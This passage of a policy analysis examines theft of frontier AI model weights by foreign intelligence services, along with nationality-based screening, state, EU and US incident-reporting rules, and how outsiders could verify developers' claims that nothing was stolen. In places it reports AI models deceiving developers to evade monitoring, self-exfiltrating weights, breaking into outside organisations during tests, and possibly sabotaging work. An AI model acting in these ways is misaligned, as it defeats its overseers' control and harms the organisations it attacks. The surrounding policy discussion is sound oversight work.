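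Their testimony is good evidence that experienced officials see a gap, but it gives little idea of how often spies succeed. The remarks reported from the hearing concern China's motives and America's resources, not any particular theft of weights. Defense One supports the officials' view by reporting that recent White House orders on quantum computing give the FBI and intelligence agencies specific work in protecting that research from spies. The White House has also told security agencies to help safeguard AI, but as of July it had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework.

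Feith made a more detailed proposal to the same committee at a later hearing, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He argued that AI developers face states with intelligence "that no private company can match". He wanted lasting channels through which agencies would share classified warnings, help vet staff and support investigations. In return, developers would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response.

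A government agency could help with attribution by telling a developer that an address in its logs belonged to a foreign intelligence service. But classified warnings can go only to people with clearances. If two cleared employees learn who broke in but can't tell the engineers searching the logs why one server matters, the investigation may not get much further. Agencies would have to release some technical details in a form that uncleared staff could use.

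Defence contractors already have a system of this kind. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) collects reports of suspicious contacts from "cleared" companies, which have government permission to handle classified information. ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) says contractors sent in more than 22,000 reports in fiscal year 2025. The agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents from these reports in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology.

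The 2,900 incidents are attempts, and many of them would not look like spying to most people. The most common method, at 28%, was approaching experts, for example by requesting a consultation or inviting them to a conference. Most contact was by email, and 15% of approaches came as academic job applications. The count could include even a polite email that an engineer deleted, and it omits thefts that nobody noticed.

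The figure covers contractors with security clearances, whatever they make, so it also doesn't measure spying on AI developers. The three most targeted categories were electronics, aeronautic systems, and a mixed group of services and other products. AI-enabled software appears further down the agency's list. Electronics replaced software among the top three this year, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026).

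DCSA's figures also illustrate how hard it is to tell whom someone was acting for. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of reporting, but the region has many governments. In several regions, the foreign entities DCSA identified were most often commercial. Presumably some were fronts for a state and others were ordinary businesses looking for an advantage.

The system is useful to AI developers because it lets an agency compare reports from different companies. Only about 13% of the reports led to an identified incident, and a single company would struggle to pick those out. If eight companies report the same strange job application, which looks to each of them like one odd email, the agency can see that it is part of a campaign.

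### Does nationality show who is a risk?

When they lack good intelligence about individuals, some officials consider nationality instead. Senators Grassley and Banks cited an April 2025 report to support the concern that Beijing can pressure Chinese researchers through relatives in China. The report may be an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which the Washington Times covered that month. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, quotes the investigation as calling American AI laboratories "perilously vulnerable to theft by China and its embedded network of spies".

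The case for treating Chinese nationality as a warning sign also rests on evidence beyond that report. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. Jones testified that Chinese intelligence services intimidate members of the Chinese diaspora in the United States. An engineer who is loyal to an employer may still give in when an official visits the engineer's parents in China. In the best-documented theft from an American AI developer, the thief was a Chinese national with a business in China.

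Critics point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and related crimes. In some of its cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese ties from the agencies that funded them, not of stealing anything. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. Both men were born in China, but Hu was a Canadian citizen and Chen an American one, so a policy aimed at a foreign state had led to the prosecution of people who were no longer its citizens.

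The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had contributed to a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, though he had seen no sign of bias in their decisions.

Some evidence suggests that such scrutiny drives researchers away. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Those who had thought about leaving may not do so, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But a developer that loses an expert to a Chinese competitor also loses that person's knowledge, without any theft.

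At a House hearing on Chinese economic espionage in June, some witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). These claims are compatible, because China could be responsible for a great deal of theft even if very few Chinese employees took part in it.

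Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 5,000 staff, 500 of them Chinese nationals. Suppose also that one in 1,000 Chinese nationals in such jobs works for Chinese intelligence, compared with one in 10,000 other people in those jobs. Nationality would then be a real statistical signal, because Chinese nationals would be ten times as likely as their colleagues to work for Chinese intelligence.

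- Expected spies among the Chinese nationals: 500 × 0.001 = 0.5
- Expected spies among the others: 4,500 × 0.0001 = 0.45

A search confined to Chinese nationals would miss almost half of the expected spies, and 999 of every 1,000 suspects would be innocent. If only one in 100,000 of the others was a spy, so that nationality multiplied the risk by a hundred instead, the search would cover about 92% of the expected spies, but 999 of every 1,000 suspects would still be innocent. Nobody has published the true rates for AI developers, so the size of the multiplier is largely guesswork.

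The numbers would also change once a foreign service learned of the rule, because the service could then recruit people the rule didn't cover. Jones's own example of the Chinese threat, John Rogers, is an American citizen. Rogers is a former Federal Reserve adviser, and Jones cited his 2026 conviction as a case of collaboration with Chinese intelligence. A check limited to Chinese nationals would have missed both Rogers and Alfozan, whether or not the charge against Alfozan is true.

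Nationality is also a poor measure of the risk that worries the senators. An American citizen with elderly parents in Shanghai may be much more exposed to threats from Beijing than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. Asking every employee who can access the weights about foreign pressure, outside jobs and undisclosed payments would reveal more about that risk. It would also give staff a reason to report threats, which they are less likely to do if they expect the company to treat them as suspects.

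Feith, who takes the Chinese threat very seriously, proposed criteria of this sort. He told the committee that insider security should look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties and openness. Ding would have met several of these criteria.

Research on universities supports a similar approach. Digital Science (2026), a company that sells research data, examined about 1.9 million researchers on federally funded work between 2016 and 2025. It found that 2% were affiliated with both an American institution and an entity on a government restricted list in the same year. Nearly half of these researchers had been at their American institution for two years or less, and existing disclosure rules may not capture their earlier ties. The company recommends screening all researchers the same way, with stricter checks for more sensitive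 work.

For an AI developer, that would mean checking most closely the small group who can copy the weights, regardless of nationality. Chinese nationals in the group would face the same questions about family and money as everyone else, and some of their answers might justify extra protection. This would be harder for source code, because most of the company's engineers may be able to read it.

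## When must a developer tell a government or the public?

None of the main reporting laws makes the thief's identity a condition, so a developer may have to report a theft without knowing who committed it. Harm is the most important condition, because the laws on reporting stolen weights in California, New York and Illinois apply only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it in secret, these laws would probably never require the developer to report it.

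### The rules side by side

The three state laws share most of their wording. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026; and SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). California's duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

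In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Two American federal rules cover cyberattacks on companies of all kinds. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Form 8-K requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for confidential reports to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

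| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
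| RAISE Act, New York | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public records requests | Same as New York |
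| EU AI Act and code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, to which the "involvement" of the model led | Five days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | None in the code; under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days from that judgement | The public | None, but the US attorney general can allow a delay | SEC enforcement |
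| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a company the rule covers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | CISA | Exempt from public records requests | Subpoena, then court action; no duty until a final rule takes effect |

In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In New York and Illinois, the penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

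In Illinois, the duty to report incidents begins on 1 January 2027, when the state's frontier AI safety Act takes effect, because the Act sets no separate starting date for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports under 1 January 2028, but in the Act that date applies to developers' published safety frameworks and yearly audits.

No trigger in the table mentions source code. The state definitions mention only weights. The two federal rules depend on how serious an incident is, so they could cover theft of anything valuable, including source code.

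### Why the state laws miss most thefts

Some summaries leave out the injury condition. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois definition as including unauthorised access to or modification of weights, without mentioning injury. A company that relied on this summary would think it had to report far more than the law requires.

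The 24-hour deadline applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not widen the duty either, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone. Suppose thieves take a model that could help design a biological weapon, and the developer expects them to use it within days. On a plain reading, this provision doesn't require the developer to warn anyone until someone is hurt. A court might read it more broadly, and most companies would surely call the police anyway.

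A theft could become reportable later, if the stolen model eventually hurt someone, but the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

The state laws define three other kinds of critical safety incident, which cover few thefts by spies:

- **Harm from a "catastrophic risk".** This means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The laws count intangible property, and a leading model may be worth more than that. But the loss must come from an incident in which a frontier model does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or evading its developer's control. People copying a file would not qualify, while a model that smuggled out its own weights might.
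- **Loss of control of a model.** This again requires death or injury.
- **Deception by a model.** A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No harm is necessary.

A developer might have to report that its model tried to hide something from it, but not that a spy stole the model's weights.

The law may also not cover some unfinished models, because it defines a frontier model by how much computing went into training it. A checkpoint saved 60% of the way through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 calculations would have used 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, so a developer could argue that the law didn't cover the checkpoint's weights.

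New York's law originally covered more incidents than California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 counted theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release as safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but no harm had to have occurred. An amending bill, which followed negotiations between Hochul and legislators, replaced this definition with California's. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days.

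New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might restore some of what the amendment removed. Nobody has tested how far that power goes.

A report that a developer files may not reach the people who investigate spies, because state officials can pass it to the federal government but don't have to. A standard report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't include who was responsible or whether that person had foreign ties.

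California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal for these reports that is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a security researcher who found stolen weights for sale could tell the state. The office's first annual summary is due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. As McGuireWoods notes, the summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so they won't reveal which developer lost a model.

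### Europe's five-day deadline

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and to protect their models against cyber and physical attack, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives the details. Independent experts wrote the code and signing it is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Regulators presume that companies that follow the code comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined.

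Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise an initial report within five days of a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The code defines exfiltration as access to the weights "or associated assets", or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A breach does not have to injure anyone to be reportable. The code does not define "associated assets", which might also cover checkpoints, credentials or source code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists exfiltration of weights among the incidents that companies must report.

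The wording leaves some doubt about whether the five-day deadline covers the theft of weights by a person. The deadline applies if the "involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach, and when a person steals a model's weights, the model did not cause the theft. A signatory's final report also has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, which makes little sense for a model that was in storage. However, the definition of exfiltration expressly includes an unauthorised actor, and those words would have very little effect if the deadline applied only when a model caused the breach.

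The broader reading fits the code's words better, but a company reluctant to report has another argument under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The company could argue that stealing weights is not a serious incident, and regulators could reply that it is serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

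The code sensibly requires a report even when the evidence is incomplete. A signatory must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model and the breach are linked, and it can note which facts it does not yet have. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the records for at least five years.

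The AI Office might also learn of a theft more slowly, through an update to a Model Report. Signatories give the office this report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable, by the time they put the model on the market. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. A theft of the weights could do so, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Signatories have a "reasonable amount of time" to write the update and must submit it within five business days of approving it.

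### What listed companies must tell investors

For a company listed in the United States, the four-business-day deadline starts when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must make this decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A company whose value rests on a few models would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best one is immaterial. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could argue this more easily because it earns most of its money from advertising.

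The rule covers incidents on a company's information systems, so it probably would not apply to a recording device hidden in a conference room, even if the device recorded the company's most valuable methods.

The US attorney general can delay disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary national security cases, the attorney general can then add up to another 60 days.

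In 2025, the Justice Department allowed such a delay for F5, an American company that makes equipment for managing network traffic. An intruder working for a foreign state had taken files from F5's product development systems, including some of its source code and information about security flaws that F5 had not yet made public. When F5 later disclosed the theft in a Form 8-K, it blamed a nation state without naming one.

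The F5 case is a useful precedent for AI developers because it concerned source code, which the state AI laws don't cover. It also shows that a company can disclose a theft by a foreign government before anyone has publicly identified which one was responsible. But F5 may have had a stronger reason to delay disclosure than an AI developer would. Early publicity about flaws in F5's products could have helped other hackers attack its customers, whereas news of stolen weights would not expose a developer's customers in the same way. The developer would need another reason to delay, such as to avoid alerting an intruder whom the FBI was watching.

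A private developer that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, and theft of weights is an obvious one for an AI company. A warning that theft "could" happen is misleading if the company knows that it already has. In 2024 Unisys, an IT company, agreed to pay the SEC $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Outsiders can't tell from such a warning whether a theft has happened, because a developer that hadn't noticed one would include the same warning.

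### Federal duties, lapsed and pending

CIRCIA could fill much of the gap state laws leave. Congress left CISA to decide which companies must report and what counts as a substantial incident. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. No company has to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect.

The proposal would apply to companies above small-business size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. One of these is information technology, so it would probably cover large AI developers, though it does not single them out. A company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality even if no one suffered an injury. Theft of model weights fits that description well, and theft of source code arguably does too.

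For about fifteen months, the federal government required some developers to report on their model weights. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as the later Illinois law, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected those weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

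The order required information about security in general and set no deadline for reporting a break-in. But a company that had to keep the government informed about who had its weights could hardly have left out a theft it knew about.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer in San Francisco concludes that a foreign intelligence service has probably copied the weights of its newest model. The company trained the model with well over 10^26 calculations, has annual revenue of more than $500 million and has not released the model. Its logs record a request for the decryption key from an unknown machine and a large transfer to a rented server. Investigators put the chance of theft at 70%, and nobody has come to harm.

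| Recipient | Private developer | Listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| State authorities | No duty | No duty |
| EU AI Office | By 6 March, if it signed the code and the broader reading is right | Same |
| CISA | By 4 March, if a final rule like the proposal is in force | Same |
| Investors and the public | No duty | Four business days after it decides the theft is material |

The state laws do not apply because nobody has suffered an injury. If someone had, the developer would have until Thursday 4 March to report in Illinois, since a 70% chance is surely enough for a reasonable belief. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and the developer might argue that so far it had only suspected one. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that had never left California.

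Under the EU code, signatories must report a theft once they are fairly sure it happened. It is less clear whether this applies to unreleased models. Signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that thefts before release count. But the AI Act regulates models that companies offer on the European market, and a developer could argue that an unreleased model is not yet on that market.

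The listed developer must also consider investors. If it decides on Wednesday 3 March that the theft is material, it must file by Tuesday 9 March. The attorney general could postpone the deadline to 8 April, then to 8 May and, in an extraordinary case, to 7 July. The developer can judge how important the theft would be without being certain that it happened. Waiting for proof that may never come would be hard to defend as reasonable.

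Unless CIRCIA's rule is in force, a private developer that had not signed the EU code would not have to tell any of the four about a theft, though its contracts might require it to report one. Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information, for example, must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a cyber incident that affects it. If the intruder had also taken customers' passwords, state data breach laws would probably require the developer to tell those customers, but it could do so without mentioning the stolen model.

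If the service had copied only source code, the same tests would determine whether the developer had to tell investors and CISA. The duty to tell the AI Office would depend on whether code is an "associated asset".

### Voluntary promises and the law

Developers can also promise to inform a government when no law requires it. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments were mainly about what a model could do, and neither included a deadline for reporting a theft, though a stolen model might have met Google's condition. OpenAI did not make its 2023 breach public at the time.

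The state laws can make such promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also follow it (in Illinois, from 2028). A developer that promised in its framework to tell the FBI within a day of suspecting a theft, and then didn't, could be fined up to $1 million, which gives lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

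All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could safely say that it had no evidence of access to its weights after a thorough search, but if it had barely looked, the same statement would be true and might still mislead people about how well it was managing the risk.

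Employees may be able to report when their company won't. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects employees more generally if they report a violation of the Act in good faith. But a security engineer who knew only that someone had copied the weights and that nobody had been hurt might struggle to meet any of these tests.

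### Should a developer report early?

Early reporting can help the authorities stop the thief and warn other developers, though it cannot bring back stolen weights. If Google had called the FBI the day it first questioned Linwei Ding, its evidence would have been weak, but the call might have stopped him from downloading the stolen files later that month.

A public announcement alerts the intruder, who, if still in the network, can delete traces or switch to a backdoor that investigators have not found. A confidential report to the government is safer, unless the intruder is reading the security team's email. But government systems can also be breached, and a collection of reports about weaknesses at AI developers would attract the same intelligence services that target the developers.

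The risk of liability also deters developers from reporting. New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue under their AI laws, but shareholders and customers may have claims under other laws. A report that weights had left the developer's systems could also lead an attorney general to ask whether the developer had followed its framework. CIRCIA offers more protection, because nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report or use that report as evidence in court.

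The fear of liability also gives companies a reason not to look very hard for breaches. Every American deadline in the table runs from when a developer discovers, decides or reasonably believes something, so if a company keeps poor logs, the deadline may never start to run. A reporting law cannot do much about this on its own, and could make it worse if careful companies file all the reports and take all the blame.

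A government could probably handle reports based on weak evidence, at least when they concern weights. If ten developers like the one in the earlier invented example each reported all 25 of a year's false alarms about staff who can read the weights, the government would receive 250 false reports a year, compared with the more than 22,000 reports that defence contractors submitted in fiscal year 2025. Reporting alarms that cover all 5,000 employees at each developer would produce 12,500 false reports, which would be much less useful.

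How sure a developer should be before reporting depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the theft happened, B the benefit of reporting a real theft early, and C the cost of reporting one that did not happen. Reporting is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a false confidential report does a tenth as much harm as a true one does good, the developer should report at any probability above about 9%. A false public announcement does more harm because it may frighten customers and move the share price. If that harm equals the good a true announcement does, the threshold is 50%. The developer in the example, at 70%, should do both, while one at 20% should report only in confidence. A public announcement does less good if the intruder may still be inside the network, so its threshold is then higher.

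It therefore makes sense for a developer to make a quick confidential report first, and a public one once the intruder is out. F5 roughly followed this order. The three states already have most of what it would require, including confidential reports and exemptions from public records requests. Deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from each definition would make thefts of weights reportable.

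It would also require a report whenever an engineer opened a folder of weights without permission. New York's discarded definition avoided this by counting a theft only if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, and that approach may be better. Neither wording would cover stolen source code, which the states would have to add separately.

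## Can outsiders check a developer's claim that nothing was taken?

After a security incident, an AI developer usually says it has no indication that anyone reached its weights or code. OpenAI said so after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest. The developer owns the records that could confirm or refute such a statement, and most outsiders have to rely on its account of what they contain.

### What an outsider would need to see

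Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. In a letter of 2 September, US Representative Casar (2026) called the claim about safeguards an assertion "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs.

Casar's questions in the dispute were about break-ins by models, but they would also apply to a theft of weights. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and he asked what period, models and kinds of test they covered, whether the company had collected network logs, and who had to read those logs.

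To check a claim that no weights were stolen, an outsider would need a list of every place that held a copy, the logs that covered each place, and the dates each log started and stopped. Gaps in logging are easy to miss. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its own models, describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on its contractors' traffic. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who checked that record would have seen no sign of a problem. Anthropic could review the traffic later only because it had kept transcripts.

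The outsider would also need to know what the investigators examined. A company might hire a forensics firm to find out how an intruder got into its email, then truthfully announce that the firm found no evidence of access to the weights. That would mean little if the firm never examined the servers that stored the weights. The brief should state which machines the investigators searched, who chose them, and which methods of theft they looked for.

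Finally, the investigators have to be free to publish their findings. American companies often hire forensics firms through their lawyers, which helps keep the findings from being used in court or reported in the news. If a company can withhold unfavorable reports, readers should give less weight to the favorable ones it releases.

### The reported security ratings

Some outsiders have assessed how well developers protect their weights. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (SL3) on RAND's five-level scale. According to the Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters's questions.

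Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. Gupta reports no reply from OpenAI.

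The ratings are second-hand, and the press accounts do not identify the reviewers or the records they used. Rosen gives her view under her own name, but she now directs research at a think tank and argues for a larger government role, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*.

Still, Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, according to ai.rud.is. It added that no leading developer meets that standard. Anthropic can judge its own security better than its competitors', but the reported rating for OpenAI is consistent with the claim. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also names SL4 in its recommendations for industry-wide security, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so the company is recommending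 stronger security than it has achieved.

Anthropic's February risk report defined "sophisticated insider" broadly, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access to them. The protections would therefore not cover theft by an engineer with that access, even one who copied files as crudely as Linwei Ding did. That leaves out many of the people a foreign service would most like to recruit.

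Anthropic also expects the task to get harder as it adds data centres whose security varies and as attackers gain better AI tools. Stopping rivals from training on Claude's answers, known as distillation, also gives them more reason to steal the weights.

A low rating makes a "no indication" statement less reassuring, though it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model. A company near SL3 has defences and monitoring meant for criminals and industrial spies, so if it hasn't noticed a foreign intelligence service, that is weak evidence that none was there.

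The August report lists ten controls on access to weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee and central monitoring. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February it had listed the same ten and marked a redaction at only one, the rule on a second employee's approval. A hidden caveat about monitoring could undermine any later claim that a search found nothing, while one about login keys would matter much less.

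### Who could do the checking?

The best existing precedent comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has examined some of Anthropic's unpublished material. METR (2025) reviewed an early report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In March, METR (2026) published a review of a later sabotage report after seeing it unredacted.

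METR has also published an unfavourable verdict, which makes its favourable findings more credible. Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

None of these reviews tried to establish whether anyone had stolen the weights. The August report did not automatically receive an outside review either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one but had not done so when Zvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

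Anthropic has since promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could follow an investigation as it happens, rather than read the company's account months later. But Anthropic does not mention security logs in its plans for the evaluators, or say who would see their findings. It has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on their funding, access and independence.

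Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Because developers' safety frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, an auditor would have good reason to ask for access records. The usefulness of those records would depend on what the framework promised, since a company that promised to "monitor access" could pass with ninety days of logs.

An audit of this kind is also better at finding bad habits than single thefts. Suppose a theft left three telltale entries in a log of a million, and the auditor reads a random 1% of the entries. The chance of seeing at least one of the three is:

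1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

Software could search the whole log, but only for signs somebody had thought to look for. An auditor would be much more likely to discover that a log was missing or that nobody read the alerts than to find evidence of a theft.

The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September also provides for an external auditor, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that refused to show its auditor the security logs or to publish the result would face embarrassment but no court order.

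A government could instead test a developer by trying to steal from it. With the chief executive's consent, government hackers would copy decoy weights without telling the security team. The government would then ask the company whether anything had been taken. Unlike an auditor, the testers would already know the answer, and they would not need access to the company's logs. The agency running the test could keep the details secret while telling Congress how often the company noticed the thefts.

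Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers stole decoys ten times and the developer noticed six. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that a real thief had taken the weights, a search that found nothing would lower it to about 4%. With only ten tests, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the remaining chance of a theft between about 8% and 1%. Even 8% could be too low, because a foreign service might be stealthier than the testers.

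Even so, "we found nothing" would be far more informative than it is now if the developer's rate of detecting break-ins had been measured. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic was an accidental test of detection, but one attempt is not enough to establish a rate.

### Sharing evidence in confidence

Outsiders may also learn more if developers can share evidence without making it public. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking and other industries already have such centres.

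If an intruder attacks one developer from a particular server, that developer can send the server's address to the centre without saying what the intruder took. The other members then have a reason to search their old logs for the address, provided they have kept them. Google had no such reason to search in Ding's case. A developer that had honestly reported no indication of access might find one this way.

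In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A group of competitors can act quickly, but it has no duty to tell the public or the government what it learns. The industry is also so small that if an anonymous warning describes an attack on a certain kind of training system, the other members may guess which developer was attacked.

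Companies worry that their warnings will be used as evidence against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from being sued for sharing technical details of an attack, which could include a description of what the attacker took. It also let competitors exchange such details without breaching antitrust law. But Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025, then revived it in November, but only until January 2026. Developers need more lasting protection if they are to rely on it.

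The Act did not excuse the poor security that let an attacker in, and a new law shouldn't either. Otherwise, a careless company could escape all liability for a theft simply by reporting it.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal definition of a "critical safety incident" that includes unauthorised exfiltration of weights, even if no one is hurt. This wider definition would not help if a company failed to recognise a theft or chose to describe it as something else. Outsiders may then have to rely on employees to report the theft.

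An engineer may know that a developer's claim that nothing was taken rests on logs from only half the servers. Current state protections might not cover an engineer who reports this. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. As introduced by Senator Grassley in May 2025, it would protect employees who report a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. They wouldn't have to show that a theft had taken place.

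The risk to employees is real. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he shared his memo about Chinese infiltration with board members. He has said the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is right, his dismissal might have discouraged colleagues with similar worries from speaking up.

Whistleblowers are a limited check. They may see only part of the evidence, and some will have grievances. They would also need a safe place to send technical records, since an employee who emailed security logs to a journalist could help the next intruder.

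### Risks and costs of outside checks

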